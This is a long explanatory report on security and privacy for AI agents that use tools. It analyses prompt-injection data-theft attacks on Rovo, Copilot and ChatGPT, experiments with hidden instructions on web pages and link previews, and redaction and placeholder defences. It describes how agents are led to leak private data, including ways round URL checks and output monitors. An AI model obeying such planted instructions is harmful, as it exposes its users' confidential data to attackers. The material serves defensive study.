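Someone also has to choose the limits before the planner reads anything untrusted. Mellafe Zuvic warns that a model must not set its own limits, because the text that corrupts a call could corrupt the limits as well.

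### Related security flaws

Several other terms appear in discussions of misled planners, and writers do not use them consistently.

| Term | Meaning | Example for the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions planted in material a model reads | The hidden note on the price page |
| Confused deputy | A program uses its authority for someone who lacks it | The planner opens contracts for the supplier |
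| Privilege escalation | Someone gains or uses permissions beyond the proper ones | The planner requests access to payroll records |
| Server-side request forgery | An attacker induces software to send a request to an unintended destination | The page reader opens an internal administration page |

Prompt injection is a means of attack, and Quarkslab stresses that it is not the root cause of the flaw in the medical assistant. A confused deputy can exist without prompt injection, as at Tymshare. An injection can also succeed without misusing any access, for example if a note on a supplier's page causes the planner to wrongly report that supplier's price as the lowest on the market but no internal data leaks.

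The boundary between confused deputy attacks and privilege escalation is less clear. Rajani and colleagues call every confused deputy attack a form of privilege escalation. *Delegation Without Trust* lists the two as separate threats, and describes escalation through injection as an agent acquiring or using permissions its task does not require. Reading the other housing contracts could fit both descriptions.

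Server-side request forgery matters here because the page reader runs on the manufacturer's premises and may be able to reach addresses that are closed to the internet. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that forged requests can reach internal services, including cloud addresses that supply login credentials. Traditionally, the attacker controls part of the request. With a planner, according to Lan and colleagues, the attacker only has to influence the model's reasoning in ordinary language, without knowing the request's exact format. Blocking private network addresses, a common defence, would protect the administration page but would not stop the planner from sending prices to the supplier's public website.

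#### The sign-in flaw in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol documents also use the term "confused deputy" for a flaw that can occur without a misled model. It affects a proxy server that connects many applications to an outside service and identifies itself to that service with a single fixed ID.

A user approves the connection once, and the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval. An attacker then registers a new application with the proxy, gives their own web address as the return address, and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen. The proxy sends an authorisation code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access in the user's name.

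This is close to Hardy's original case, because the service cannot identify which application sent the request from the proxy's ID. The proxy can fix this by requesting the user's consent separately for each application. That fix would not help the purchasing assistant, so a vendor that says it has dealt with "the confused deputy problem" may be referring only to sign-in.

### The lethal trifecta

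In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) proposed a simpler way to recognise dangerous combinations of tools. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Almost any web request can carry the data out, including one that loads an image or one made when the user clicks a link.

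The purchasing assistant has all three elements, although it cannot send email or post anything online.

| Tool | Private data | Text from outsiders | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract store | Yes | Yes, clauses that suppliers drafted | No |
| Finance ledger | Yes | No, if it returns only totals | No |
| Web search engine | No | Yes, titles and extracts | Yes, queries to the search company |
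| Page reader | No | Yes, whole pages | Yes, addresses to any website |

Live web retrieval brings in untrusted content and provides a way to send data out, so adding it to an assistant that already reads internal data completes the combination needed for data theft. Page requests are more useful to a thief than search queries because they go straight to whichever website the planner chooses. A search query goes to the search company, and the untrusted page's author may never see it.

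Willison does not measure how often such attacks succeed, so his "easily" is a judgement based on many reported cases. He notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of these, usually by closing the route the data left by, which fits the idea that theft needs all three elements. But he warns that vendors cannot protect users who combine tools from different sources themselves, which the Model Context Protocol makes easy.

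The trifecta covers only data theft, so it is narrower than the confused deputy problem, which involved no theft at Tymshare. If the purchasing assistant could change suppliers' bank details in the ledger, a malicious page could cause serious losses without any private data leaving the company.

### Three harder cases

#### A stored copy of the web

OpenAI's offline search setting for workplace customers answers queries from stored pages. If an assistant used only fixed copies like these, a note in one could still lead the planner to open other contracts, but the final request would not reach the supplier's server.

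For this to work, the page reader also has to use the stored copy, and a missing page must not trigger a live request. The application also must not load images from addresses in the planner's answer, because the manager's browser would then send a request to those addresses. A link in the answer is less dangerous because the manager has to click it. Using a stored copy removes one way for data to leak, but the planner still reads untrusted content.

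#### A planner that can only read

Read-only tools cannot change an organisation's data, which would prevent an accident like Tymshare's. They can still be used to steal data, because a request for a web page is also a message to the website. Organisations sometimes regard an assistant as safe because its tools are read-only, but all four tools in the purchasing assistant are read-only and the attack still works. Surapani and colleagues therefore include low-risk reads among the calls that need authorisation.

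If a read-only planner also has no live web access, and the application displays its answer as plain text, a malicious page has far fewer ways to cause harm. It can still distort the answer. For example, the manager might accept a poor price from Brennick because a stored page exaggerated what other sellers charge.

#### Outside text in an internal ticket

Switching off web search does not remove all untrusted content. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes a practice target the security firm built, in which an AI agent handles customer support tickets. Testers found that an ordinary customer account they created could add notes to other customers' tickets, and they used such notes to influence the agent. In the general pattern, according to Bishop Fox, the tools work as designed and the permissions are valid, but the source of the instructions is no longer trustworthy.

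The exercise also included a service that exposed secret keys, so it does not show what injection could have achieved alone. But it does show why internal storage is a poor reason to trust a text, since someone outside the organisation may have written it. A ticket system that sends replies to customers can supply the whole trifecta by itself, with other customers' records as the private data, a customer's message as the untrusted content, and the reply as the channel for sending data out.

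The manufacturer's contract store has a milder version of the problem, since Brennick's lawyers may have drafted parts of the contract. Siu and colleagues classify sources as authenticated or unauthenticated, and in their cooking example the user's pantry database is authenticated. Classifying a ticket system or contract store as authenticated would give an outsider's words the same trust as the company's own.

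Labelling each text by its author would be more accurate, but authorship is easy to lose. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into a ticket, the ticket system will probably record the employee as the author.

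## Attacks on workplace assistants and how often they succeed

Security researchers have made several commercial assistants collect internal data and send it to an outsider's server, as the instructions on the hostile price page told the purchasing assistant to do. Each attack needs a way to get the attacker's instructions to the assistant and a way to send the data out. The assistant collects the data using the signed-in user's access.

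| Case | Entry point | Authority used | Way out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian Rovo, by link ("RovoBlast") | A link that filled in the chat box | The user's access to internal pages, tickets and connected services | A web-research agent | Fixed in July 2026 |
| Atlassian Rovo, by file | Hidden text in an uploaded document | The same | A tool that opens web pages | No confirmed fix |
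| Microsoft 365 Copilot ("SearchLeak") | A link to Copilot's search page | The user's access to mail, calendar and files | An image request passed on by Bing | Fixed by mid-June 2026 |
| ChatGPT ("ShadowLeak") | Hidden text in an email | The agent's access to the user's Gmail inbox | A web address with data added to it | ChatGPT may no longer alter addresses |
| ChatGPT ("ZombieAgent") | An email | The agent's access to connected services such as Gmail | A choice among ready-made addresses | Fixed in December 2025 |

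### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is Atlassian's AI assistant. It searches the company's Jira, which tracks a team's tasks as tickets, and Confluence, which stores internal pages. Customers can also connect it to services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. According to The Hacker News (2026), Rovo is on by default for apps on the Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. In August 2026, two security firms published different attacks on it, two days apart.

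#### A link that starts a task

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how an attacker could send an employee a link to Rovo's chat page with instructions for the chat box in it. Rovo ran those instructions as if the user had typed them. If the employee was signed in, a single click started the task without a warning or request for confirmation.

Rovo then searched for data using the employee's access. To get the data out, Varonis used ResearchAgent, a built-in tool that answers questions by visiting websites in several steps. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* lists three demonstrations in which researchers extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint files containing personal data.

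Varonis also asked Rovo what it could read, and Rovo's output listed databases, archives, Slack and much else. A model's description of its own access is weak evidence of what it can actually read. The demonstrations are better evidence, but they cover only some of the listed sources.

According to the timeline in loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, published on the bug-reporting site Bugcrowd, Atlassian received a report of the flaw on 4 November 2025 and fixed it eight months later, on 8 July 2026. Atlassian changed its own servers so that links with this parameter no longer run instructions automatically, and customers did not need to install anything.

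This flaw was easier to fix than most prompt injection flaws. Rovo's software could detect that the text came from a link, so it could stop the text from running without relying on the model to determine whether the instructions were genuine. Text inside a document that the user wants Rovo to read is harder to handle, because the model has to process it to complete the task.

#### A file, with web search switched off

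PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack that begins when a user uploads a guide to managing a backlog of tasks and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide cause Rovo to search Jira and Confluence, add what it finds to a web address on the attacker's site, and open that address. The attacker then reads the tickets and pages in the site's log. When the user returns to the chat, they see suggested ticket updates and no sign of the theft.

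An administrator can switch off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation, but PromptArmor reports that the attack still works. The setting removes the search tool but leaves the tool that opens pages.

According to an announcement on Atlassian's community site, agents "will stay strictly internal" when web search is off, so an administrator could easily overestimate what the setting does. The Hacker News points out that Atlassian's documentation does not explain whether turning web search off stops Rovo from composing a web address and opening it by itself.

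There is less evidence for this attack than for the link. PromptArmor is the only source for the finding that it works with web search off, and nobody has published an independent reproduction. PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", which overstates it, since the user has to upload the file and ask for help with it. However, the user never gets a chance to approve the request that sends the data out.

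PromptArmor demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded file, but suggests that the same instructions could arrive in a customer's support ticket, a connected service or, with search on, a web page. It also notes that Rovo displays images from web addresses in the model's answers, which could give attackers another way to extract data, but it did not demonstrate a complete attack on Rovo using this method.

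#### Atlassian's response

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up in June and July, heard nothing further, and published on 5 August. On 8 August, The Hacker News found no update to the report and found that neither security firm had explained whether Atlassian's July fix affected the file-based attack.

An Atlassian spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company was helping customers set up protective controls and was investing in further solutions. The spokesperson described prompt injection as an industry-wide problem and said an attack requires a user to give Rovo untrusted content. Atlassian advises checking that any content comes from a trusted source.

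That advice is hard to follow because the instructions in PromptArmor's file were invisible to the user, and the link in Varonis' attack led to a genuine Atlassian address. The statement does not mention the page-opening tool, and Atlassian does not appear to have confirmed a fix for it since.

Customers can reduce their exposure by limiting which apps and groups may use Rovo. However, if an organisation has several Jira products on one site, blocking Rovo in one of them leaves its chat and search available through the others.

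### Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2026, two months before the Rovo disclosures, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar entry point in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The search page for business customers accepted a query in its web address, and Copilot followed any instructions in that query. An attacker's link led to a real Microsoft site, so software that blocks suspicious links was unlikely to stop it. Varonis had reported the same weakness in the consumer version of Copilot in January and was surprised to find it again in the business version.

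Copilot itself had no internet access in this mode, so Varonis used the victim's browser to send data out. The instructions made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an image in its answer, with an email's title in the image's address. The browser's request for the image would contain that title.

Microsoft had two protections against this. The first turned any code in the answer into plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The second allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites. Bing was an approved site, and Varonis found a way to make Bing fetch an image from an outside address. The request that reached the attacker's server came from Microsoft's own computers.

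Varonis' demonstration extracted only an email's title, but a title that contains a security code can be enough to steal an account. The firm says an attacker could have taken anything the user could open, including salary files and acquisition plans. This is plausible because Copilot searches with all of the user's permissions.

Microsoft has fixed the flaw. The Next Web reports that Microsoft gave it an official identifier on 4 June and rated it critical. The attack needed the link, the early display and the help from Bing, so blocking any one of them would have stopped it.

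SearchLeak shows why cutting off a planner's web access is not enough if the application still loads images from the planner's answers.

### ChatGPT and the repair that failed

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT, its repair, and an attack on that repair. Researchers at the security firm Radware carried out the first attack, which they called ShadowLeak, against Deep Research, the ChatGPT agent that writes long reports. They sent an email with hidden instructions to a user who had connected Gmail. When the agent read the inbox for an ordinary task, it followed the hidden instructions, added private data to a web address and opened that address.

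The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own network would not have detected it.

OpenAI responded with a rule that ChatGPT may open a web address only exactly as received, even if instructed to add something to it. This blocked ShadowLeak's method, which had put the stolen data in the address.

Zvika Babo, one of the Radware researchers, then found a way around the rule and named it ZombieAgent. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses in advance. ChatGPT opened some of them, unchanged, in a particular order, and the attacker could work out the private data from that order.

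This is an implicit flow in Denning's sense, because only the choice of address depends on the private text. A choice between two addresses can convey one bit, and choosing from a larger set conveys more per request. Stealing data this way is slow, but a password or a contract price is short enough that it could still be taken.

Babo reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. Babo also demonstrated ways to keep stealing data from a user's later conversations and to spread the attack to other people.

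PromptArmor's main criticism is that Rovo does not check whether it constructed the address it is about to open. OpenAI added a check of this kind to ChatGPT after ShadowLeak. If Atlassian did the same, the check would stop the attack that PromptArmor demonstrated but perhaps not one modelled on ZombieAgent.

### Demonstrations and real thefts

All five cases are demonstrations by firms that sell security. Varonis and PromptArmor both invite readers to book a product demonstration, and each has a commercial reason to play up the danger. The responses of the companies whose products were attacked help check these reports. Atlassian paid a $6,000 reward for the link report, Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, and OpenAI changed its product twice. The file-based attack on Rovo has no such confirmation.

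A demonstration proves only that an attack can work, because the researchers chose the instructions and could try again until they succeeded. Varonis writes that one click was "usually enough" to make Rovo retrieve sensitive data, but does not report how many attempts failed.

None of these reports describes a theft from a real organisation. The Hacker News makes this point about both Rovo attacks and notes that it does not prove that nobody has used them. Victims may not notice an attack, since PromptArmor found no trace in the chat, ShadowLeak bypassed the company's network, and Varonis expects the audit records of its attack to resemble ordinary research.

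Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection. The evidence supports treating these attacks as feasible, but it doesn't support an estimate of how common they are, because criminals may develop such tools without stealing data with them.

The disclosed attacks also begin in different places from the purchasing example. Varonis compares RovoBlast with ten other attacks on AI products. It lists four of the eleven as starting with a link, three with an email, and the others with a document, a web form or a code repository. At least four sent data out through Microsoft or Google services, which companies seldom block.

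Both Rovo attacks used the web tools to send data out rather than to deliver malicious instructions. Experiments are more useful than the disclosed cases as evidence on assistants that read a hostile web page.

### Hostile pages and many models

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent much like the purchasing assistant, with one tool that searched a company's internal documents and another that fetched text from websites. The documents contained a secret about a fictional Project Alpha.

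In each trial, the user asked the agent to summarise a blog post. The post reproduced part of a Wikipedia article and also contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to find the secret and send it to a server that the researchers controlled. The attack succeeded if the secret appeared in that server's log. This is a stricter test than reading the agent's answer, because it confirms that the secret was actually sent.

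The researchers varied the hidden text by rephrasing, shortening or lengthening it, translating it into Hindi, encoding it, or adding invisible characters. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* reports a total of 1,068 attempts per model.

Some models followed the hidden instructions consistently, while models from certain providers resisted nearly every attempt. Size was a poor predictor of resistance, and some small models did better than large ones. Rall and colleagues conclude that well-known attacks still work. Help Net Security interprets the results as a sign that training matters more than size.

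That reading is reasonable, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of training, because models from different providers differ in ways other than size and training against attacks. A failed attack also does not always mean that the model resisted it. To leak the secret, a model had to understand the hidden text, search the documents, write a correct web address and open it. A weak model might fail at one of these steps, particularly if the text was encoded, and so look more secure than it is, as Gemma-3-4B did in MosaicLeaks.

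Two other design choices made the attack easier than it would usually be against a real company. Rall and colleagues sent the agent directly to the hostile page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the page into the search results. The agent also had no protection apart from the model's own training, and most commercial products have more. But the researchers tried each version only once, and they point out that an attacker who repeats an attempt or changes it slightly may do better.

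### Data that leaves behind a harmless answer

*Silent Egress*, published by Lan and colleagues in February 2026, examines link previews, an even less visible entry point. Many assistants fetch a preview of any link that appears in a conversation, which adds the page's title and description to the planner's context, although the user may never look at them. The researchers placed instructions in these previews and recorded the agent's network traffic.

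In 480 trials with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model run locally, the user always asked for a summary of a page. Private data leaked in about 89 per cent of trials. A safety check on the agent's output failed to flag 95 per cent of those leaks, so data leaked undetected in roughly 85 per cent of all trials.

The 95 per cent figure probably applies more widely than the 89 per cent figure, because it depends mostly on which of the model's outputs the safety check covers, rather than on how easily one small model follows a stranger's instructions. A check that covers only the final answer will miss data stolen through a web request, however capable the model is, as long as the model then writes a normal summary. PromptArmor saw the same pattern in Rovo, where the suggested ticket updates looked ordinary.

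Lan and colleagues also had the agent split a secret across several requests. This cut their measure of leakage in any single request by 73 per cent and got past simple filters that look for a whole secret in one message. Restricting where the agent could connect worked considerably better than changing its instructions, which gave limited protection.

The set-up favoured the attacker. The private data was already in the context, so the agent did not have to find it. The agent's standing instructions explained only how to call tools and contained no security advice. The application passed on the page's text without removing hidden parts. However, the researchers attacked with simple, explicit instructions that they did not try to disguise, so a more skilful attacker might have succeeded against a better-protected agent.

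### From old figures to current models

Neither experiment gives a rate for the leading models of late 2026. Rall and colleagues tested models that were available by autumn 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the leading ones. Lan and colleagues tested a single small model, which a company would be unlikely to choose as the planner for a demanding task. Their 89 per cent rate does show the risk of running a small model locally with no other protection. If the manufacturer moved the planner to its own machines, it would keep the contract from the model company but might end up with a planner that is easier to mislead.

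The wide spread in Rall and colleagues' results is also a reason not to rely on another model's figure. Models tested in the same month ranged from almost no leaks to consistent leaks, so an average is a poor guide to any one of them. A company needs results for the model it plans to use, preferably tested with the tools and protections it will have.

Developers often publish attack success rates in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. These rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. One developer may report the share of single attempts that succeed, and another the share of test scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeds. The second figure will be higher for the same model.

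### One attempt and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The probability passes 50 per cent at the 69th attempt.

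| Success rate for one attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |

To keep the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts down to 1 per cent, the model would have to resist all but about one attempt in 20,000.

The 87 per cent risk applies to a single manufacturer only if it faces all 200 attempts. If assistants from 200 different manufacturers each read the supplier's price page once, the supplier has an 87 per cent chance of stealing prices from at least one of them and can expect about two successes. Each manufacturer's own risk from that visit is 1 per cent. To face the 87 per cent risk itself, a manufacturer's assistant would have to read 200 hostile pages. Ordinary pages would not add to this risk.

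Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that 1 per cent of possible wordings always work on a model and the rest never do. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen wording 200 times has only a 1 per cent chance, because the result is the same every time, while trying 200 different random wordings gives about an 87 per cent chance.

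Because anyone can buy access to most commercial models, an attacker can also test many wordings in private and publish only one that works. A model that resisted 99 per cent of Rall and colleagues' 1,068 attempts would still have leaked about eleven times, and an attacker needs to find only one of these successes. The manufacturer's assistant might then read just one hostile page, but that page would be much more likely to succeed than the model's average rate suggests.

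Defences that stop a fixed list of known attacks generally do less well against attackers who can study the defences and adapt. For example, OpenAI's rule about web addresses did less well against ZombieAgent.

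## Limiting what a cloud planner sees

Even if a cloud planner resisted every hostile page, its host would still see the contract, the ledger total and the comparison between them. To reduce that exposure, an organisation has to change what goes into the planner's context, which raises the question of how little the planner can receive and still plan well.

The purchasing task suggests that a cloud planner may need less data than it usually gets. To choose its next step, the planner had to know that a contract with a unit price existed and that the web might list comparable prices. The contract price of 4.20 euros mattered only when someone compared the two prices. In PlanTwin, their design for cloud planning, Yu and colleagues likewise argue that planning depends mostly on which objects exist, how they relate and what one can do with them, and rarely on their exact contents.

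### Redaction

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive strings before text leaves the organisation. Redaction software usually uses patterns to find strings with a fixed format, such as email addresses or card numbers, and a named-entity recogniser to find some of the rest. The recogniser is a program trained to mark the names of people, companies and places.

In the Brennick contract, redaction would probably remove the supplier's name and the signatories' phone numbers. It would leave the renewal terms and the description of the housings. It would remove the price only if someone had configured the software to treat prices as sensitive.

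In *PAAC*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how often personal details survive common redaction methods, using 1,000 texts in which people had already marked those details. The table shows results for the best version of each method.

| Redaction method | Emails missed (%) | Names missed (%) | Addresses missed (%) | Credentials missed (%) | All types missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
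| Presidio, Microsoft's redaction toolkit | 0.0 | 25.8 | 52.0 | 64.2 | 33.1 |
| spaCy, a language-processing library, with hand-written patterns | 4.5 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 76.9 | 21.1 |
| Patterns written by three leading AI models | 0.4 | 5.6 | 15.8 | 63.0 | 13.3 |

Credentials are hard to detect because, unlike emails, they have no common format. The low figure for names in the last row makes the result look better than it is. It depends on a pattern from GPT-5 that hides any run of capitalised words, and 80 per cent of the items it hid as names were something else. In a contract, it would probably also hide headings such as "Unit Price".

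Yuan and colleagues also prove a simple limit. If a text contains s sensitive strings on average and the software finds a share r of them, the expected number that reach the cloud is at least

(1 − r) × s

If software detects 90 per cent of 20 sensitive strings, at least two get through. The software never touches the strings it misses, so they leak whether it deletes, encrypts or adds random noise to the ones it finds. On a set of puzzles about family relationships, about 40 per cent of names leaked, both when the software deleted what it found and at every noise setting.

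Redaction can also remove too much, which is partly why Salesforce turned masking off for its agents.

### Typed placeholders

A typed placeholder hides a value but keeps its role in the task. PAAC, the system that Yuan and colleagues built, relies on these placeholders. In their example, Alice has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent, and she asks how much will remain after she pays. The cloud model receives BALANCE and RENT instead of the amounts, and replies with the plan subtract(BALANCE, RENT). Alice's device puts the amounts back, runs the subtraction and gets $234.

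False amounts would work less well than placeholders such as BALANCE. If the device sent a false balance of $1,500 and a false rent of $980, the cloud model might do the subtraction itself and write 520 in its reply, and no lookup table could turn 520 back into the real difference, 234. The model can't do arithmetic on the word BALANCE, so it has to call the tool.

PAAC handles a request as follows:

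1. The user writes a checklist of what counts as private. It can include things that redaction software has no category for, such as order numbers.
2. A small model on the user's device reads the request and proposes which strings to hide and what to call them.
3. Ordinary software checks that restoring the values would reproduce the original text. If it would not, the software keeps only the pairs whose values really occur in the text.
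4. The software adds the pairs to a table on the device. It never deletes an entry, so a value stays hidden for the rest of the task once it is in the table.
5. The cloud model plans a tool call that contains placeholders. The device fills in the values and runs the tool.
6. The small model condenses the result into short findings. The software hides the private values in those findings and sends them to the cloud model.

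Steps 5 and 6 repeat until both models agree that the task is finished, or until they reach a limit of ten rounds.

Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC on two simulated customer-service jobs, for an airline and a retailer, and on 20 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks. The cloud model was Gemini 3 Flash and the local one was Qwen3-4B. The table compares PAAC with the same cloud model used alone with pattern-based redaction.

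| Benchmark | System | Tasks correct, nothing hidden (%) | Tasks correct, strictest policy (%) | Private values exposed, strictest policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | PAAC | 84.7 | 64.0 | 15.7 |
| Airline | Cloud model with redaction | 88.7 | 66.7 | 49.9 |
| Retail | PAAC | 89.8 | 58.5 | 16.2 |
| Retail | Cloud model with redaction | 59.6 | 28.4 | 51.5 |
| GAIA | PAAC | 58.3 | 31.7 | 20.0 |
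| GAIA | Cloud model with redaction | 48.3 | 23.3 | 15.1 |

On the two customer-service jobs, PAAC exposed about a third as many private values as redaction did. On GAIA, redaction exposed slightly fewer than PAAC, though the difference was not statistically significant. Many of GAIA's private values are ordinary names and dates, which redaction software handles well.

PAAC was already ahead on the retail tasks with nothing hidden, so its large lead there is mostly not due to its privacy method. Yuan and colleagues credit the local model, which checks and condenses each result. Hiding the values raised PAAC's failure rate on these tasks from about one in ten with nothing hidden to about four in ten under the strictest policy. The loss depends on how the cloud model plans, however. A version of PAAC that explores several branches in parallel got 60 per cent of the GAIA questions right at both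 settings.

The exposure figures count only exact strings that remain in the text sent to the cloud. Yuan and colleagues deliberately leave the labels unprotected because the planner needs them. The model company would therefore learn that Alice has a balance and pays rent. In the purchasing task, it could still learn that CONTRACT_PRICE is higher than MARKET_PRICE.

The exact values are harder to recover. Yuan and colleagues asked an AI model to guess them from everything the cloud had received, and the model recovered at most 0.7 per cent of them on any of three simpler benchmarks.

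PAAC also gives tools the real values, which could make query leakage worse. Suppose the planner writes the web query "price of PRODUCT_1 for ANNUAL_VOLUME_1 units". The device would fill in 300,000 and send it to the search company. A planner that could see the number might have left it out. The manufacturer would need a rule for which values the device may restore for each tool, which brings back the problem of labels and permitted recipients.

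A planner that works with placeholders also can't use its own knowledge of what they replace. Yuan and colleagues mention travel planning, where a model that doesn't know the destination needs a map or a flight search for everything it would otherwise have remembered. Hiding the words "cast aluminium pump housing" would prevent the planner from using what it knows about castings.

### Abstract descriptions

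PlanTwin goes further and sends the planner no text from the documents at all. Local software turns each document into a short standard form in four stages:

1. **Extraction:** the software decides what kind of object it has and what a planner could use it for.
2. **Redaction:** it removes names, file paths, passwords and similar strings.
3. **Generalisation:** it replaces exact values with broad ones. A date becomes "today", "recent" or "stale", and a count becomes "one", "few" or "many".
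4. **Projection:** it copies what remains into a form with fixed fields and no space for free text.

For the Brennick contract, the form might describe a recent, restricted document of the class "supply contract" that contains prices, volumes and dates. It might also show that the planner can compare the document with other items or search it for terms. The document would be named something like "artifact_17".

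The planner replies with a list of operations from a fixed menu, such as extracting terms from artifact_17 and comparing them with another item. A local program called the gatekeeper checks each operation against the organisation's rules, asks a person for approval if the rules require it, and runs the operation on the real document. It then puts the result through stages 2 to 4 before the planner receives it.

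The menu of operations determines how much the planner can do and learn. If the only operation were "process the project", the local software would have to do all the reasoning, whereas an operation like "read line 42" would let the planner collect the whole file one line at a time. Yu and colleagues aim for operations between these extremes, such as a security audit of one file.

#### A disclosure budget for one contract

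Several vague facts can identify a document when someone puts them together. PlanTwin therefore gives each field a cost and keeps a running total for each object. This is the calculation for the Brennick contract:

| Field | Cost of each | Number disclosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Class | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Content tags | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Use tags | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Freshness | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
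| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **All fields** | | | **8** |

A link to another document costs 3, because relationships are especially revealing, so one link would bring the total to 11. If B is what the planner has already learned about an object, Δ is the cost of the new fields and τ is the object's limit, the gatekeeper allows the disclosure only if

B + Δ ≤ τ

With an invented limit of 10, the gatekeeper would release the full description but withhold the link. The planner would receive information about a contract and a set of payments, but not the fact that they concern the same supplier. Sending a field again does not count toward the limit, because it gives the planner no new information.

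Yu and colleagues present the budget as a practical rule, not a mathematical guarantee. In an experiment that gives reason for caution, they gave an adversary the description of one file and a list of 15 candidates, and asked which file it was. Random guessing succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time. Knowing only the kind of file raised this to 33.5 per cent, knowing the kind and the class to 78.6 per cent, and using every field in the test to 94.1 per cent.

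The kind and the class together use only 2.5 points, so a limit that allows the eight-point description would also allow most of the identification in this test. However, the adversary had a big advantage because it started with a list of candidates and their properties. That is realistic for code based on a public project, but a model company is unlikely to have such a list of a manufacturer's contracts. The experiment also ran without the budget, so it doesn't measure how much the default limits help.

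Yu and colleagues do prove a bound for one situation. If at least k objects share everything the planner has learned, and each is equally likely beforehand, an adversary names the right one with a probability of at most

η / (η + k − 1)

Here η is the largest factor by which the adversary's outside knowledge can make one candidate more plausible than another. With five matching contracts, the bound is 20 per cent if the adversary has no useful outside knowledge (η = 1), and 71 per cent if that knowledge can make one contract ten times as plausible as another (η = 10). If a manufacturer has only one contract of that description, k is 1 and the bound is 100 per cent, so there is no protection.

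#### PlanTwin's results

Yu and colleagues wrote 60 synthetic tasks in ten areas, from coding to document review, and planted passwords, keys and personal details in the material. They scored each plan by how well its operations matched a list of expected ones, with 1 as a perfect match. These are the results for the planner Kimi K2.5, with the best local planner for comparison:

| What the cloud planner receives | Plan quality | Listed secrets exposed (%) |
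|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.843 | 100 |
| Redacted text | 0.887 | 16.5 |
| PlanTwin's descriptions | 0.808 | 0 |
| Nothing (best local planner) | 0.567 | 0 |

Two of the other three cloud planners, GLM 5 and MiniMax M2.5, also planned nearly as well from descriptions as from the full context, but Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.832 to 0.689. Redaction failed mostly in the coding tasks, where it missed 88 per cent of the secrets, including database logins written into the code. It missed none in document review.

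PlanTwin exposed no secrets in testing because its form has no field that could contain one. Yu and colleagues still found no exposed secrets when they switched off the redaction stage in one experiment. The result confirms that the software works as intended, but it doesn't measure what a planner could infer. In the journal version, Yu and colleagues limit the claim to passive observers and acknowledge that an object's structure can still identify it.

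Redacted text scored higher than full context, even though redaction only removes information. Shorter, cleaner text may have made the right operations easier to pick, and three of the four planners did score higher with redaction. But some of the difference may be noise. PlanTwin with Kimi scored 0.808 in the main test and 0.773 in a later experiment on 58 of the tasks, a difference as large as the one between PlanTwin and full context.

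The measure is also narrow because it checks which operations the planner chose, not whether they produced a correct answer. A plan to "extract the price" and "compare it with the market" would get full marks even if the local software then extracted the wrong price. The results suggest that a good planner can usually pick about the same operations without reading the documents. They don't show that redaction improves planning, or precisely how much PlanTwin worsens it, if at all. Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between PlanTwin and full context with Kimi, but a comparison on 58 tasks can easily miss a real loss.

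The first version of the paper reports a utility loss below 2.2 per cent for the complete pipeline, relative to a version of PlanTwin that skips redaction. The journal version adds a more relevant comparison, with planners that see the full context, and reports a loss of about 4 per cent for the three better planners.

The budget also has to last across tasks. When Yu and colleagues kept one running total across 58 tasks, the planner used up the budget in all ten areas. Average plan quality hardly changed, but in coding it fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because the same files came up repeatedly. A purchasing assistant that keeps returning to a few large contracts would probably have the same problem. Resetting the budget for each session would restore the quality. PlanTwin gives objects new random names each time to make sessions harder to connect, but a sufficiently unusual description would still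 connect them.

### Trimming each delegated step

*PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which a small local model runs the whole task and uses a cloud model only for particular steps. The cloud model is then more like a tool than a planner, and privacy depends on what the local model includes in each request. Without further controls, it tends to include too much. A request to find a dentist might contain the user's home address, insurance number and diary, along with details from an earlier task.

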